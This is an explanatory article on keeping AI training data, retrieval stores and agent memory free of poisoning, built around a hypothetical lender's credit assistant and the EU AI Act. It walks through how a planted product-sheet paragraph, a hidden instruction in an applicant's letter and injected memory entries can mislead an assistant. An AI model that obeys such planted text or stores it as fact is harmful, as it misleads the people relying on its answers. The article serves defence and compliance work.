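# Data-integrity requirements for AI training data, retrieval stores and agent memory

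## The three data stores and how false entries get into them

A data-integrity requirement for an AI system is a rule that obliges someone to keep the system's stored data free of improper additions, changes and deletions. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, depend on stored data in three places. Developers set a model's internal parameters from training data. Many systems also search a collection of documents for every question and give the model both the question and the passages they find. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and the collection with its index is the retrieval store. Agents, which are systems that use a model to carry out tasks over many steps, often keep notes, called agent memory, that they read in later sessions.

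Poisoning means deliberately adding or altering entries in any of these stores so that a system relying on them behaves as the attacker wants. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that someone who controls outside content can steer a RAG system's answers without touching the model or the prompt the user sees.

In a hypothetical case, a software company supplies a lender with a credit-assessment assistant. The company fine-tuned the assistant's model on 50,000 past loan files. When a loan officer asks about an application, the assistant searches 200,000 passages of policy and product terms that the lender maintains. It also keeps a memory of earlier cases. The company controls the training data, the lender controls the retrieval store, and the assistant writes most of its own memory.

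### Training and fine-tuning

During training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one) with the token that follows, and adjusts the parameters to make the prediction slightly better. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, specialised set. Each of the lender's files pairs an application with a human's decision, and the model learns whatever patterns connect the two, including those nobody wrote down as policy.

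Once training ends, a model's parameters stop changing, and they contain no list of the files that shaped them. The model therefore cannot identify the passage behind a correct answer, as Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*. A false training file has no effect until the next training run, and then it affects the resulting model for as long as that version stays in service. Deleting the file afterwards does not change the model, so the dependable remedy is to retrain without it. Fine-tuning the error away is a weaker option because it requires access to the parameters and, according to the same paper, degrades the model's existing abilities.

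Anyone who influences a file before the developer collects it can write to the training data. For the lender's assistant, that means the loan officers who recorded past decisions and the staff or contractors who cleaned and labelled the files. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), considers poisoning hard to carry out in practice because the attacker needs control over the training process. That seems right for 50,000 files inside a company, but less so when a developer trains on text from the open web, where any published page may end up in the training set.

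The real cases in NIST's account all involve models that kept learning after release. In 2016, Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations on Twitter, after less than 24 hours. Attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted near-copies of one ransomware family to the VirusTotal service so that it would misclassify the family. If the supplier retrains the credit assistant every quarter on recent decisions, the assistant becomes more exposed to such attacks.

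### Retrieval-augmented generation

RAG exists largely because training is a clumsy way to keep a model up to date. With RAG, the lender can change a lending rule on Tuesday and have the assistant apply it on Wednesday without changing the model.

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages, typically of 100 to 1,000 tokens according to *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026). The simplest splitter cuts at a fixed length with some overlap, so a lending rule and its exception may land in different passages. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. An index stores the vectors for fast searching.

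When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector $v$ of $m$ numbers, and the system compares $v$ with the vector $w$ of each passage. A common measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(v, w) = \frac{v_1 w_1 + v_2 w_2 + \dots + v_m w_m}{|v| \, |w|}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. Dividing by the lengths of the vectors, on the bottom line, means that only their direction affects the score. In a toy example with two-number vectors, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. The system keeps the *k* highest-scoring passages, where *k* is a small number that the developer sets. Some systems match exact words instead, or combine the two methods. Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, call this step the primary decision-making component of a RAG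 system. The formula does not account for whether a passage is true or who wrote it.

Finally, the system pastes the selected passages into the prompt. The standard template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) numbers each passage, gives its source and page, and includes an instruction to answer using only that material and to cite it. This instruction discourages the model from inventing things, but it also gives a false passage in the prompt the same standing as a true one.

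Anyone who can add or edit a file in a connected folder can write to the retrieval store, even if they have never logged in to the AI system. In Bedrock, the AI platform of Amazon's cloud business AWS, file additions, changes and deletions take effect only after the operator syncs the source, according to AWS's *Sync your data with your Amazon Bedrock knowledge base*. New vectors can then take a few minutes to become searchable. An entry stays until someone changes or deletes the document and syncs again.

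Removal can be incomplete. When AWS customers delete a whole data source, they can choose whether to delete or keep its vectors, so the wrong setting can leave passages searchable after their source has gone. More elaborate indexes also hold text that a model derived from the passages. Tang and colleagues describe RAPTOR, which groups passages, summarises each group, and then summarises the summaries. After a false passage is deleted from such an index, its content may remain in several layers of summary until the operator rebuilds them.

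### Agent memory

A language model retains nothing from one session to the next. What looks like remembering is text that the surrounding software saved and later put back into the prompt. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes this as a loop of writing, managing and reading:

$$a_t = \pi(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step *t*, the agent's policy $\pi$ (in practice, the model) chooses an action $a_t$ based on the new input $x_t$, the records that $R$ reads from memory $M_t$, and the agent's current goals $g_t$. The update $U$ then computes the next memory from the old one, the input, the action, the observed result $o_t$ and any reward signal $r_t$. Stored records affect later records through the agent's actions, so one bad write can contaminate the store for many steps.

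AWS's AgentCore service implements agent memory in a typical way. According to AWS's *Memory types*, short-term memory keeps the raw conversation. A background process then extracts what seems worth keeping, merges it with existing records and saves the result as long-term memory. If a customer mentions a favourite shoe brand, the agent can bring it up in another conversation weeks later. The new record becomes available a minute or more after the conversation, according to AWS's *Save and retrieve insights*.

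An agent can also generalise from past cases. Du gives the example of a support agent that handles hundreds of returns and condenses them into the rule that customers who received damaged items within seven days qualify for express replacement. The company may never have written such a rule. AWS's *Episodic memory strategy* describes a similar function in AgentCore, which summarises each finished case as an "episode" and then draws general lessons, called "reflections", from multiple episodes. The developer decides whether a lesson stays with one user or applies to all of them. The credit assistant works this way, and the lender wants the lessons to apply to all its officers, so a mistaken lesson from one officer's cases affects all of them.

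The question of who can write to memory has a less obvious answer than for the other stores. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) identify four write channels in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*:

- An explicit instruction tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores it as given.
- A standing policy in the system prompt (the developer's fixed instructions) tells the agent to save whatever seems relevant, and the model judges what qualifies.
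- The agent condenses its history into memory when the conversation grows too long or the session ends.
- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure.

All four draw on whatever the agent has been reading, including web pages, emails and documents from strangers. An outsider with no access to the memory can therefore write to it indirectly, through text the agent reads. Since September 2026, developers have also been able to submit content directly for long-term extraction, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports direct ingestion to long-term memory* (2026). Records created this way have no stored conversation as their source.

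Agents recall memories either by searching for them, much as in RAG, or by loading the whole memory. Dash and colleagues compare an agent system of each kind. HERMES copies its persistent memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool. A false memory in HERMES will therefore be in the next session's prompt, whatever the topic.

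Memories can last indefinitely. *Designing lifecycle policies for AgentCore memory*, AWS guidance reposted by HKU SPACE, says AgentCore has no built-in deletion by age and recommends a nightly clean-up job. Part of that job merges related memories into one summary and deletes the originals. This saves space, but anyone who later wants to remove a false memory may find only a summary that mixes it with true ones.

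For the lender's assistant, the three stores compare as follows.

| Store | Who can write to it | When an entry takes effect | How long it lasts | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data (50,000 files) | The supplier's data staff; officers whose past decisions fill the files | After the next training run | As long as that model version is in service | Retrain without the file |
| Retrieval store (200,000 passages) | Lender staff and anyone else with upload rights to a connected folder | Minutes after the next sync | Until someone changes or deletes the document and syncs | Delete the document, sync, and rebuild any summaries |
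| Agent memory (earlier cases) | The assistant, under the influence of everything it reads; the developer's own code | A minute or more after the conversation | Indefinitely, unless the operator sets an expiry | Delete the record and every lesson drawn from it |

Agent memory is arguably the hardest of the three stores to protect. It is nearly as easy to write to as a shared folder, and removing false entries can mean finding and correcting conclusions the agent has already drawn from them.

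### One false passage, from upload to loan

Suppose an outside broker earns commission on every loan the lender approves. Brokers may upload product sheets to a shared folder that is included in the assistant's retrieval store. The broker uploads an ordinary sheet that is accurate except for one paragraph: "Returning customers need no income check, because the lender verified their income at the first application."

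Nobody reviews the sheet, because the broker is authorized to upload it. That night the scheduled sync finds the new file, splits it into passages, computes their vectors and adds them to the index. The false paragraph is now one of 200,000 passages there and has done no harm yet.

Some days later, a returning customer who has lost their job since their last loan applies for another and does not mention the job loss. The officer asks the assistant what income evidence a returning customer must provide. The broker worded the paragraph with this question in mind, so its vector is very close to the question's and it ranks first. The lender's genuine policy, that officers must verify income before any offer, ranks third. Both passages go into the prompt.

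The two passages don't obviously contradict each other, because the genuine one states a general rule and the false one reads like an exception to it. A careful human reader would probably reconcile them in the same way. The assistant answers that no income check is necessary and cites the product sheet. The officer sees a clear answer with a source, skips the check and approves a loan that the customer cannot repay.

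The assistant then records that it approved a returning customer and that no income check was required. After several such cases, it forms a general lesson that returning customers don't need income checks. If the lender finds the sheet, deletes it and syncs, the passage disappears from the retrieval store, but the lesson stays in memory and the assistant can keep applying it. If the supplier fine-tunes the next version on that year's decisions, the bad approvals enter the training data as examples of correct practice.

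### What is not poisoning

If an employee of the lender had typed the same paragraph by mistake, the assistant would have given the same wrong answer, and nothing in the text would distinguish this honest error from the broker's attack. Dash and colleagues give a comparable example, a network guide that describes re-entering one's credentials at a certain outside address as standard procedure. It contains no command and reads like ordinary documentation. Unlike someone who makes a mistake, an attacker chooses wording that the search will find and can try again if the passage is deleted. Checking passages for accuracy helps against both errors and attacks, but a check that works well on mistakes may do much worse against someone who is trying to get past it.

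Outdated entries were once true. The lender might really have waived income checks for returning customers until last year, in which case the passage is authentic and unaltered but now wrong. Agent memory is also prone to outdated entries. The AWS guidance that HKU SPACE reposted mentions a support agent that treated a billing dispute as active four months after it was resolved.

Memory can go wrong even without false input. Du calls one such process summarisation drift, in which each round of condensing drops details that come up rarely. In Du's illustration, an agent with 50 interactions a day has condensed its history at least three times after a week, and a day-one instruction never to call the production database directly tends to vanish by the third round. Similarly, the credit assistant could start with a true record that small overdrafts need no income check, lose the word "small",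 and be left with a false record that overdrafts of any size need none.

Prompt injection is closer to poisoning, and the two overlap. A prompt injection is text in the material a model reads that the model takes as an instruction. For example, an applicant might hide a line in a supporting letter telling the assistant to treat the stated income as verified. If the assistant obeys while it reads the letter and saves nothing, the effect normally ends with the conversation. Memory poisoning, by contrast, "goes after what the assistant is allowed to remember afterwards", says David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026). If the assistant stores the applicant's line as a fact or a preference, the injection has become memory poisoning. If someone places the line in the lender's library, the assistant reads it every time the search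 selects that passage, so the line is an injection and the retrieval store is also poisoned.

Attacker text can get into an agent's memory during ordinary development work. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), an article from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, describes a case found by Cisco researchers. When a developer copied a code project and let the coding agent Claude Code install its dependencies, attacker text could enter the agent's persistent memory. The text then influenced the agent in other projects and after reboots. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, closed this particular path by removing user memories from the system prompt.

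Data theft differs from poisoning because it harms confidentiality and can leave every entry unchanged. A thief might question the credit assistant until it reveals the lender's internal policies, or use a membership-inference attack, which tests whether a particular person's file was in the training data. An attacker can also use poisoning to steal data. Microsoft (2026) describes a hypothetical attack in which hidden instructions in a shared document have no effect for days, until an unrelated message leads the assistant to write the attacker's text into its memory. The attacker then receives every later update to the user's schedule.

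## Deciding what integrity is to be guaranteed

A supplier could truthfully promise the lender that the retrieval store has integrity even with the broker's paragraph in it, because "integrity" has several meanings. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) separates three of them. Data integrity means that nobody has changed, destroyed or lost the data by accident or without authority. Source integrity means that the data deserve trust because of where they came from and how people and programs handled them. Correctness integrity means that the information is accurate and consistent. Shirey discourages using the last term without a definition because it is neither well known nor precise, but correctness integrity is probably what most buyers think they are getting.

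### Five properties and one false paragraph

For AI stores, it helps to divide the integrity guarantee more finely, into five properties that each need a separate check. The broker's paragraph saying that returning customers need no income check has all five.

- Unaltered since admission: the stored text is the text that came in. Nobody touched the broker's sheet after the upload.
- From the stated source: the named author really supplied it. The sheet carries the broker's name, and the broker wrote it.
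- Admitted by someone entitled to admit it: the lender gave brokers upload rights to the folder.
- Faithfully transformed: the passages, vectors and summaries still match the document they came from. The splitter kept the paragraph whole and the embedding model gave it a correct vector, which is how the search found it.
- Complete and current: nothing has gone missing, and nobody has put back an older version. The index holds the latest sheet, and the genuine policy too.

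Hashes (short fingerprints computed from a text) and digital signatures can show that an entry is unaltered and who vouched for it, but they don't stop anyone from altering it. Shirey notes that a data integrity service can only detect and report changes, since preventing every change would require an error-free system and no malicious user with access. So a guarantee that an entry is unaltered means only that a change will be detected if someone runs the check.

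Completeness is easy to overlook because every remaining entry can pass its own check. Suppose an administrator restores a backup from last year, when the lender still waived income checks for returning customers. Every passage in the backup has a valid signature, but the store as a whole is wrong. Shirey makes a similar distinction for network traffic between protecting each packet and protecting the whole stream against insertion, reordering, deletion and delay. To detect the restored backup, the lender needs a trustworthy record of what the store should contain today.

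Faithful transformation is easier to check for some steps than for others. Software can split a document again, recompute the vectors and compare the results with the index. It can't check a summary this way, because a document can have many acceptable summaries. When the overdraft note loses the word "small", the result is unfaithful even though every program ran as designed. A person or another model has to compare the meaning of the summary with its source.

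The lender could most obviously have improved entitlement. If brokers had been entitled to write only about product terms, they would have had no right to add a sentence about income checks. But ordinary access control works on files and folders, so someone would still have had to read the sheet to notice that it contained a lending rule. Narrower rights also wouldn't protect the lender from its own staff. If the manager in charge of credit policy signs the same false sentence, it has all five properties, however carefully the lender has set its permissions.

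Truth therefore needs a separate check. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2024), a web standard for signed digital documents such as driving licences and degree certificates, makes this explicit. Verifying a credential establishes that it is an authentic and current statement by its issuer. The recipient must then judge the claims by their own rules before relying on them. For the broker's sheet, this means comparing the paragraph with the approved credit policy, which is feasible. Checking a past loan decision in the training data may not be feasible, because nobody can tell whether the approval was sound until the customer has had time to repay.

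### Biba: trust can only fall

Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force, set out one of the two classic models of integrity. Work on military computer security had until then concentrated on who could see information, and Biba wanted rules for who could change it. He defined a system as having integrity if people can rely on it to keep to a defined code of behaviour. The definition does not require the code itself to be good.

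In the model, someone outside the system assigns an integrity level $I$ to every program and every stored item. Under the strict version, a program $s$ may read an item $o$ only if the item is at least as trusted as the program, and may write to it only if the program is at least as trusted as the item:

$$s \text{ reads } o \;\Rightarrow\; I(s) \le I(o), \qquad s \text{ writes } o \;\Rightarrow\; I(o) \le I(s)$$

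If a program $s$ reads item $o_1$ and writes to item $o_2$, then $I(o_2) \le I(s) \le I(o_1)$. The same inequality holds at every further step, so information cannot reach an item more trusted than the one it came from, however many programs it passes through. The write rule alone would stop only direct tampering. MITRE illustrates an indirect attack with poison hidden in someone's food. The broker's attack was also indirect, because the broker never touched a lending decision, only something that the assistant would read.

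Suppose the lender puts credit policy at level 3, staff notes at level 2, and everything from brokers and applicants at level 1. If the assistant runs at level 3, it cannot read the broker's sheet, so the attack fails, but it also cannot read the loan applications a credit assistant needs. If it runs at level 1, it can read everything, but it can write only level 1 memories, which no level 3 program can use.

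Biba also described a more flexible version, the low-water mark policy. A program may read anything, but its own level drops to that of the least trusted item it has read:

$$I_{\text{after}}(s) = \min\big(I(s),\, I(o)\big)$$

An agent that reads one web page drops to the web's level and can't write to anything more trusted for the rest of its run. MITRE concedes that the policy "has rather disagreeable behavior", because a program can lock itself out of the items it needs to change, and only a restart helps. A restart may not help an agent with a memory. If the memory held a single record from the web, HERMES would drop to the web's level as soon as it loaded its memory, whereas OpenClaw would drop only after retrieving that record.

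Under a third version, the ring policy, a program keeps its integrity level whatever it reads, and only the write rule still applies. The program must then validate its own inputs. The lender's assistant in effect works this way, and it failed to validate the broker's paragraph.

Biba's least restrictive proposal seems to deserve more attention than it gets. It gives every item a "corruption level", the lowest level of any information that could have influenced it, and forbids nothing. The assistant's lesson that returning customers need no income check would carry a 1, so an auditor would know that an outsider's text might have influenced it. But corruption levels can only go down. In a busy system, most memories would probably carry a 1 before long, and auditors could no longer use the level to separate the suspicious ones from the rest.

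The strict policy suits training data that a company has approved file by file, because a training job runs rarely and its inputs are known in advance. It works badly for a model trained on the open web because, taken literally, it would give that model and everything it writes the same integrity level as an anonymous web page. Anyone who deploys such a model for serious work has in effect decided to trust it more than its data. Text also has to keep its integrity level when agents process it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes how untrusted text can lose its link to its origin when an agent paraphrases it, when a trusted tool repeats it, or when an attacker plants several items that seem to confirm one another.

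### Clark and Wilson: certified procedures and divided duties

Biba's strict rules provide no orderly way to promote an entry from a less trusted level to a more trusted one. Businesses need one, since a bank updates its ledgers from slips that members of the public fill in. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), by David Clark and David Wilson, starts from accounting practice and presents a model that controls the procedures used to change data.

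Under the model, nobody edits protected data directly. Users run procedures that an expert has certified as taking the data from one valid state to another, and the system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data. Duties are divided so that no single person can complete a sensitive transaction alone, and whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. Every procedure adds enough detail to an append-only log for an auditor to reconstruct what happened. A separate set of procedures checks that the data are valid, for example that the books balance. Outside input can become protected data only through a certified procedure that, for any possible input, either converts it properly or rejects it.

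This approach would also suit the lender's retrieval store. A broker's upload would go to a holding area, someone from credit policy would read it and decide whether to admit it, and the sync job would index only admitted documents. Someone who knows the real rule would then have checked the broker's paragraph before it was indexed. That person might still skim a long product sheet and miss the paragraph, so the review would reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

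Agent memory fits the Clark-Wilson model much less well. A language model turns the conversation into a stored record, and nobody can certify what it will write for every possible input. The same agent also reads the source, drafts the note and decides whether to keep it, which is the concentration of duties that Clark and Wilson wanted to prevent. Having a second model approve the notes helps only to the extent that the two models fail on different texts.

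Training data, retrieval stores and agent memory have no equivalent of balancing the books. Many errors in a ledger show up when the totals are checked, but no such arithmetic can reveal a false passage in a library of 200,000. An auditor can confirm that the log records an approval for every passage, but not whether those approvals were right.

### Against whom the promise holds

A threat model is a description of what an attacker can do, knows and wants. Without one, even a simple promise such as "unaltered since admission" is hard to interpret. If the lender keeps its list of hashes in the same database as the passages, checking the passages against the list will catch a careless contractor who changes a passage but not its hash. But it will miss a change by a database administrator who also updates the hash.

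Published threat models differ considerably in how much power they give the attacker. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, assume the attacker knows the defence, the model, the contents of the store and even the user's question, but limit how many retrieved passages the attacker controls. This seems the better choice, since secrets leak and an operator can at least try to enforce a limit on numbers. Louck's attacker may write any amount of untrusted content but cannot forge the label that records where an entry came from, break cryptography or take over the channel through which the user authorises actions. All of Louck's guarantees depend on those origin labels being correct. For the lender, they therefore hold only if every upload folder and tool connection correctly identifies its source.

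The attacker's target also matters. The broker aimed at a single question, but a more ambitious attacker might try to influence the answers to all future questions about income evidence without knowing how officers will phrase them. Xu and colleagues found this broader aim, or its counterpart in data theft, in 31 of the 64 attack papers they surveyed, but only 2 of the 56 defence papers presented defences designed for it. A supplier who cites a published defence is therefore probably citing evidence about fixed, known questions.

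### Up to how many false entries

Some designs allow a bounded guarantee that the answer cannot change if at most *k* entries are false. Voting is the simplest of these designs, and its arithmetic can be done by hand.

Suppose the assistant retrieves ten passages about a returning customer and asks the model the same question ten times, each time with only one of the passages. Eight of the answers are A (the customer must show proof of income) and two are B (no check is necessary). The system reports the majority answer. An attacker who replaces one of the A passages takes a vote from A and gives it to B, so the margin shrinks by two. With $n_A$ and $n_B$ votes at the start and *r* replacements, the margin becomes

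$$(n_A - r) - (n_B + r) = n_A - n_B - 2r$$

The starting margin of 6 falls to 4 after one replacement and to 2 after two, when A still wins by six votes to four. A third replacement ties the vote at five each. A is therefore guaranteed to win after two replacements, whatever the attacker writes in them, but not after three.

The tie deserves some care. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, prove the corresponding bound for training data and include the tie-break in the formula. With two possible answers it comes to

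$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{n_A - (n_B + t)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $t$ is 1 if a tie goes to B and 0 if it goes to A, and the brackets mean rounding down. For eight votes against two, this gives 2 in one case and 3 in the other. A lender would sensibly fix the rule in advance so that ties go to the cautious answer, which would then survive a third replacement.

The calculation also works backwards, which is useful because the operator sees only the actual votes, some of which may already be the attacker's. If the count is eight to two for A and at most two passages are false, correcting them could at worst bring it to six to four, so A would also have won without the attack.

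What counts as one bad entry depends on the attack. In Levine and Feizi's scheme, the developer divides the training files into groups, trains a separate model on each group and lets the models vote. Adding or removing a file affects only one group, and so at most one vote. Altering a file counts as removing one and adding another, because the changed version may fall into a different group. A bound of 2 therefore covers two added loan files but only one altered file. The difference is reversed in a retrieval store, where Xiang and colleagues distinguish injecting passages from modifying them. Injected passages push the lowest-ranked genuine ones out of the top ten. If the two B votes came from the lowest-ranked passages, the attacker would displace them first, and A would still win after four injections.

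A percentage can be misleading here. *PRA-RAG* (2026) tests another provable way of combining passages. In its default setup, the system retrieves eight texts and the attacker controls 20% of them, which rounds down to one. A share of the retrieved passages also doesn't translate into a share of the store. Forty false passages would make up only 0.02% of the lender's 200,000, but if the attacker wrote them all to match one question, they could fill all ten retrieval places.

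The guarantee depends on three conditions. First, each vote must depend on one passage alone. In an ordinary RAG system, all the passages share a prompt, so a single false one can sway the whole answer. Second, the answers must be easy to count. Xiang and colleagues note that plain voting does poorly on free text because it treats "Mount Everest" and a full sentence naming Everest as different answers, so their system, RobustRAG, counts keywords or combines the model's word-by-word predictions instead. Third, something other than the voting must limit the number of false passages to *k*. If a broker may upload any number of sheets, the lender has no grounds for assuming that only two of the ten will be false.

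At the lender, the condition most likely to fail is that useful genuine passages outnumber malicious ones. Xiang and colleagues point out that otherwise even a human reader could not work out the right answer from the passages alone. A web search on a popular question may return ten pages that answer it independently, but a well-kept policy library tends to state each rule once. If a search returns one genuine passage on income checks, one false passage and eight about other things, the useful vote is tied one to one, and no counting method can tell which passage is genuine. Storing ten copies of the policy wouldn't really help, since the broker can make copies too. Controlling who may admit a lending rule protects a store like this better than voting does.

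Even where the bound applies, it guarantees only that the attacker can't change the answer. If the eight genuine passages are out of date, the system will return the same wrong answer with or without an attack.

### A template for the claim

The evidence for a claim can be a record, a test or a proof. Test results need the most caution. Xiang and colleagues warn that testing a defence against known attacks overstates its strength if a better attack exists, and that stronger attacks, adapted to the defence, have repeatedly overturned such results in AI security. A proof avoids this problem but covers only what its author modelled. In their work, a certified accuracy of 80% means that the system provably answers 80% of the questions in a particular test set correctly under the stated limit. Its accuracy on the lender's own questions could be higher or lower.

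Louck gives a good example of a guarantee that states its limits. Under it, no untrusted outside item can cause a consequential action, such as a payment, unless at least two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user freshly authorises that action. The guarantee doesn't cover answers that merely inform the user, so a false memory may still influence them. A program proved the claim for a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions by checking all 3,270 reachable states. Louck acknowledges that extending the result to larger systems relies partly on an argument made by hand.

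A usable claim about a store can follow this pattern: *in this store, this property holds against this attacker, up to this number of bad entries, as shown by this evidence.* For the lender, four such claims might read as follows.

| Store | Property | Against whom | Up to how many bad entries | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Every file is unaltered since approval, and none is missing | A contractor who can edit files but not the approved list | Any number of edits or deletions, all detected before training | Fresh hashes of all 50,000 files, compared with the list |
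| Retrieval store: admission | Only credit-policy staff admit documents | A broker with upload rights and no others | Any number of uploads | Access settings, the admission log and trial uploads that should fail |
| Retrieval store: answers | The answer to a yes-or-no question stays the same | Someone who can rewrite passages and knows the question | Two of the ten retrieved, if the vote is eight to two | The vote count for that question, plus a control that keeps false passages to two |
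| Agent memory | No record drawn from an applicant's letter leads to an approval unless an officer confirms it | An applicant who controls the letter but not the origin labels | Any number of records | A proof about the design, and tests that the running system follows it |

"Any number" is a reasonable value where a control blocks or detects each bad entry separately. It would be a reason for doubt in a claim about answers, where the number is usually small and can be zero, as it currently is for the lender's assistant.

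## Working out which European duties apply

The lender and its supplier can choose which of these claims to put in a contract, but from December 2027 the EU's AI Act will also impose duties that they cannot negotiate away. Like EU product-safety law for goods such as toys and medical devices, the Act requires whoever puts a product on the market to show that it meets certain essential requirements. Its data rules focus on training, so they fit the supplier's 50,000 loan files much better than the lender's 200,000 passages or the assistant's memory.

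### Roles and dates

The requirements on data and security apply to high-risk systems. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives evaluating people's creditworthiness as an example. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the supplier is the provider, because it develops the assistant and sells it under its own name. The lender is the deployer, because it uses the assistant under its own authority.

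The provider owes most of the duties, but a deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, as Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not foresee or plan it in the conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. In their view, retrieval is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it and assessed its risks. The supplier therefore has a reason to describe the lender's library in its assessment, including who may write to it. If the assessment covers only documents written by staff and the lender later connects a folder that brokers can upload to, the lender has a weaker argument that it has not become the provider.

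None of these high-risk duties applies yet. A July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026, the date given in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, stand-alone systems in sensitive areas, including employment and access to essential services, must now comply from 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Credit assessment counts as access to an essential service, so the lender must comply from the earlier date. The legislators explain in the recitals of the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that late technical standards and slow national preparations had made compliance more burdensome than they expected.

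Two exceptions might help the supplier. The Act exempts some systems in the sensitive areas if they pose no significant risk of harm, but the provider must document that assessment before the product goes on the market. An assistant that officers consult about whether to lend would probably not qualify. The Act also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, unless someone significantly modifies them. The European Commission's FAQ explains this exception but still gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026, the date set before the postponement. A supplier who releases a newly fine-tuned version every quarter should not rely on this exception for long.

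### The loan files

The European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, sets quality criteria for training, validation and testing data. Article 3 defines training data as data used for training a system "through fitting its learnable parameters", and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* confirms that the Omnibus did not change this definition. Fine-tuning fits these parameters, so the loan files count as training data. Developers use validation data to tune other settings and the learning process, and testing data to check the system independently before release.

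Under Article 10, the supplier must have practices covering the data's origin, cleaning and labelling, the assumptions about what it measures, possible biases, and any gaps. The data must also be relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose and, as far as possible, "free of errors and complete".

Article 10 arguably requires the supplier to look for errors that hashes and signatures cannot detect, such as a bad approval in an unaltered file. But it does not require the supplier to detect later changes, restrict who may add files, or keep a list of what the set should contain. "Complete" probably means that the files should include enough of the kinds of borrower the lender serves. A supplier could document the origin of every file and still have no way to notice that a contractor changed a hundred of them the night before training.

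The European Commission's *Article 15* also requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks meant to manipulate "the training data set (data poisoning)" or pre-trained components. The supplier probably started from another company's general-purpose model and cannot inspect the text that trained it. Nannini and colleagues conclude that the supplier must therefore obtain the model maker's technical documentation and account for the model's known limitations in its own risk management. The amended Article 25 also requires a written agreement on information and technical access with whoever supplies a model or service for a high-risk system.

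### Whether Article 10 reaches the retrieval store

Under the Act's wording, the lender's passages are not training data, because the assistant's parameters stay the same when it reads them. Article 10(6) also suggests that the quality criteria do not cover data that a finished system consults. For systems built without any training, it applies the criteria only to testing data, even though such a system may depend entirely on a stored collection of facts or rules. If the legislators had wanted to cover that collection, this would have been an obvious place to do so.

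The Act also has a separate term, input data, for data "provided to or directly acquired by" a system, from which it produces an output. A passage fits this description once the search selects it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, on record-keeping, certain biometric systems must log the "reference database" against which they checked their input. So the legislators considered stored collections, at least for biometrics, but set no quality criteria for them.

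The best support for the opposite view is the European Commission's summary of Article 10, which extends the requirements to every dataset that a high-risk system uses, "even those not involving model training". The Commission labels its summaries as non-binding, and this one is hard to reconcile with Article 10(6). But the purpose of the rule also gives the opposite view some support. Suppose the supplier moved the lender's policy from the fine-tuning data into the searchable library. The assistant would give much the same answers based on the same text, yet the text would no longer have to meet any quality criteria. It seems odd for the protection of borrowers to depend on that engineering choice.

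On either view, copies of the store can fall under Article 10 when the supplier uses them to develop or test the system. If the supplier uses a sample of the lender's documents to choose the passage length and the number *k* of passages to retrieve, the sample is arguably validation data, because those settings are not learned in training. If it runs its release tests against a copy of the library, the copy is arguably testing data. If it fine-tunes the embedding model on the documents, they become training data. The broker's sheet arrived after the release, so none of these uses brings it under Article 10.

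Article 10 probably does not apply to a live retrieval store, so a buyer should not assume that a supplier's conformity assessment covered one.

The lender has its own, weaker duty as a deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer who controls the input data must ensure that they are "relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the intended purpose", but the article does not mention errors. The broker's paragraph was relevant enough to rank first, and it is unclear what would make a policy library representative. Article 10 mentions errors separately, which suggests that data can be relevant and still contain them, although one could argue that a false rule is never relevant to a correct lending decision.

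Article 26(1) may be more useful, because it requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they follow the provider's instructions for use. If the instructions allow only credit-policy staff to add documents to the library, the lender has a legal duty to enforce that restriction. A buyer therefore needs to read both the Act and the supplier's instructions to know what the law will require for its retrieval store.

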